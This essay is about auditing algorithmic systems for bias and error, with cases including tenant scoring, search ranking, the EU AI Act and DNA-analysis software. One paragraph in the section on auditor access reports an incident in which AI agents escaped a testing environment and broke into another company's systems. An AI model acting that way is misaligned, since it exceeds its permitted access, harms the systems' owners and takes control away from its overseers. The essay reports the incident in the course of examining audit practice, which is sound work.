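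A model's discrimination comes partly from its builders' choices, but one company's records may not show where the bias began. SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants, used credit scores in its calculations. Tenants argued that Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely to have poor credit histories, and that SafeRent's score ignored the guaranteed rent that comes with a housing voucher. The company settled in 2024 for $2.28 million and agreed to change its scoring. Chien and colleagues use the term "cascading bias" for bias that carries over from earlier decisions in this way. SafeRent's records would show that it chose to use credit scores, but not how the lenders and credit bureaus behind those scores had treated people.

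Complete records can also contain a bias that retraining will not reveal. Kleinberg and his co-authors describe a man who feels threatened by competent women and hires only women who interviewed badly. If nobody records the interviews, a model trained on the people he hired will underestimate women, and so will one that an outsider retrains on the same data. In the table, the effect of his decisions would be part of the last five points, so it would look like a difference the firm did not cause. Kleinberg and his co-authors recognise this selective labels problem and say that solving it will probably require natural experiments as well as computer science.

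A model is still easier to test for bias than human judgement, because nobody can rerun a manager's decision with one fact changed. The man in the example would be at least as hard to expose if the firm had no model. Where managers can override a model, good records will show when they did so, but not why.

### Access to the organisation

Auditors without a court order depend on what companies agree to share. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than permission to query a model. Their term "outside-the-box access" covers training data, code, documentation, internal test results and details of how people use the system. This access can help an auditor design tests and trace a fault to its source. For example, an auditor who learns that a company's human raters were unrepresentative knows to look for the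 biases those raters may have had. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets directly have found hateful and abusive material that others had overlooked.

Companies worry that auditors will leak trade secrets, so Casper and colleagues suggest several safeguards. A company could give auditors mock versions of its model and data, then run the tests they write on the real ones. Amsterdam had a similar arrangement with Lighthouse Reports. Auditors could also work at the company's offices, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear sites, and sign confidentiality agreements like those in financial auditing.

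Auditors who have documents still need to test the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every auditor should at least be able to query the model, because the answers are evidence about the actual system. A design document may describe a version that the company has since changed. It is also unclear how much documents improve audits. Goyal and colleagues, who measured the value of model access, queries and computing power, suggest extending their method to documentation and logs.

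Access is less useful if the company sets the terms. Goyal and colleagues describe the aftermath of a security incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In the only external investigation, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They were limited to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

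Outsiders can sometimes get data without a company's agreement. In the UK and the EU, people have a legal right to request the personal data an organisation holds on them. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), a study of Uber's pay and pricing, explains how researchers can use these requests for audits. However, the people who volunteer their data may not be typical, and their files will not show what the company's designers intended.

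### Audits by the people who use a system

In a participatory audit, people affected by a system judge it by standards they set themselves. Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) tried this with a search engine in *All Eyes on the Ranker*. They recruited 21 people through posters and mailing lists at a university and held three 2.5-hour workshops. Participants searched a copy of Wikipedia, first with a simple program that matches keywords and then with a neural network that ranks pages by meaning.

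For the query "famous doctor", the neural network scored 1, the maximum, on a standard measure of whether relevant pages come first, while the keyword program scored 0.09. But participants noticed that most of the neural network's results were about men, many of them European. They also wanted to know where the articles came from and how to report a bad result. One compared the available filters to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier".

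This is good evidence that a relevance score can miss things users care about. It is weaker evidence that only users could have found them, because counting the men and women in the results would also have revealed the imbalance. The researchers had also prepared participants by showing them a search for "chemist" that returned few women. Participants did add explanations of why the results mattered, for example that repeatedly seeing mainly Western sources could narrow what people know.

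The last task tested whether participants would notice tampering. The researchers added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to the entry for a person named Helen Keaney, which lifted it from 17th place into the top five for the query "Tylenol", a brand of painkiller. Although they had been asked to audit the system, participants initially accepted the results, and became suspicious only after the organisers had repeatedly asked them to look more closely. Rezk and colleagues think the neural network's earlier success had made people trust it. That is plausible, but tiredness could also have contributed, because every workshop did this task last.

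### What standards and laws require

Official guidance increasingly takes this broader view. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides bias into three categories. Systemic bias comes from institutional practices, statistical bias from unrepresentative data or faulty calculation, and human bias from the way people think. Schwartz and colleagues say that current remedies focus on statistical bias and overlook the other two categories. They also warn that no practice or combination of practices is a "panacea". The guidance is voluntary, so it does not oblige organisations to look beyond their models' outputs.

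Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding, covers the data used to build and test high-risk systems, including many used for hiring, credit and public benefits. Developers must consider where the data came from, how people labelled them and what they are supposed to measure, and must look for possible biases and gaps in the data. These duties match several steps of the investigation described above, but they apply to the developer, who may know little about how a hospital or employer will use the system.

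Article 27 requires public bodies and some private organisations, such as lenders that score people's creditworthiness, to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. They must describe how they will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harm it could do and how people will oversee it. The assessment could have prompted the hospital to think about patients who cannot answer the phone. But private employers that use hiring tools generally do not have to do this assessment.

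Neither duty applies yet. An amending regulation that took effect in July 2026 postponed the main requirements for uses the Act lists as high-risk, including these two, until 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). It also created a new legal basis for processing sensitive data to detect bias (A&O Shearman, 2026). That should make it easier to test for bias by ethnicity, for instance, but only where someone has the data or can collect them. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the delay only postpones the problem.

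### DNA software that passed its audits

A narrow investigation can satisfy a standard that calls for a broad one. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines audits of software that US crime laboratories use to analyse DNA. The software calculates how many times more probable the DNA evidence is if a suspect contributed to it than if an unknown person did. Laboratories must test the software before using it in real cases, and a 2020 standard, ASB 018, sets out what the tests should cover. The study concerns errors in general rather than bias between groups, but it illustrates what can go wrong with a standard for audits.

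The researchers compared the standard with five audit reports from four laboratories, totaling more than 280 pages. They concluded that every report could count as complying with the standard, but that none met its goals.

One of those goals was to test the software together with the people who use it. An analyst has to tell the software how many people's DNA is in a sample, and a wrong number can change the result. In one New York audit, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples. But two of the other audits used the true number, which an analyst would not know in a real case. The standard allows this because it has separate requirements for measuring accuracy and for evaluating what users enter, so a laboratory can meet both without measuring how users' mistakes affect accuracy.

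Under the standard, audits should also set limits on when laboratories may use the software. Two federal courts have excluded DNA results because the samples were outside the range that the laboratory had tested. Yet none of the five reports ruled out any type of sample because of the failures it found. In Maryland's audit, the software missed up to 16% of true contributors and wrongly implicated up to 1.3% of other people, and the report described its performance as "as expected". The audit did not set a maximum acceptable error rate in advance, and the standard did not require one, since laboratories only have to "address" accuracy.

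Jin and colleagues deliberately read the standard, ASB 018, as permissively as possible. Only one of the five reports includes a claim of compliance, and three predate the standard. All five concern STRmix, which 91 US laboratories use. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving such software. The study is therefore better evidence of what the standard allows than of how most laboratories behave. But a judge who hears that an audit complied with ASB 018 may assume that it did more than the standard requires.

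### Independence, cost and when to stop

Some of the DNA audits may not have been independent. According to a memo in Colorado's report, the software's developer submitted the audit summary and data to the laboratory, and one of New York's reports carries the developer's copyright notice. Commercial auditors have a different conflict of interest. Rezk and colleagues note that where rules are vague, companies can choose auditors whose benchmarks suit them, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. New York City's hiring law leaves similar room for choice. US financial auditing limits this problem through common standards and rules against conflicts of interest, and Casper and colleagues suggest that AI auditing could adopt similar ones.

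Broad investigations are also expensive. The participants in the search study received £40 each, but the researchers also had to build a search engine, run the workshops and analyse the transcripts. Kleinberg and his co-authors acknowledge that storing everything a court might need could cost some companies a lot, though they expect automation to help. A small employer might reasonably decide that a full investigation costs more than the hiring tool is worth, and that would be a reason not to use the tool.

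It is also hard to know when an investigation is thorough enough. ASB 018 requires laboratories to perform "sufficient" studies but does not define "sufficient". To check whether the software gives consistent results, Maryland tested one sample and one of New York's audits tested eight.

An investigator can sometimes stop when the remaining unknowns could not change her conclusion. Suppose the hospital's model flags 80% of the people in need in the first group but only 170 of 300 (57%) in the second, and 20 files from the second group are missing. Even if all 20 people needed care and the model flagged every one of them, the second group's rate would rise only to 190 of 320 (59%), so she can stop looking for the files. But this reasoning works only for unknowns she can list and put limits on. It can't help her decide whether to interview another nurse, who might mention a problem nobody has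 thought of.
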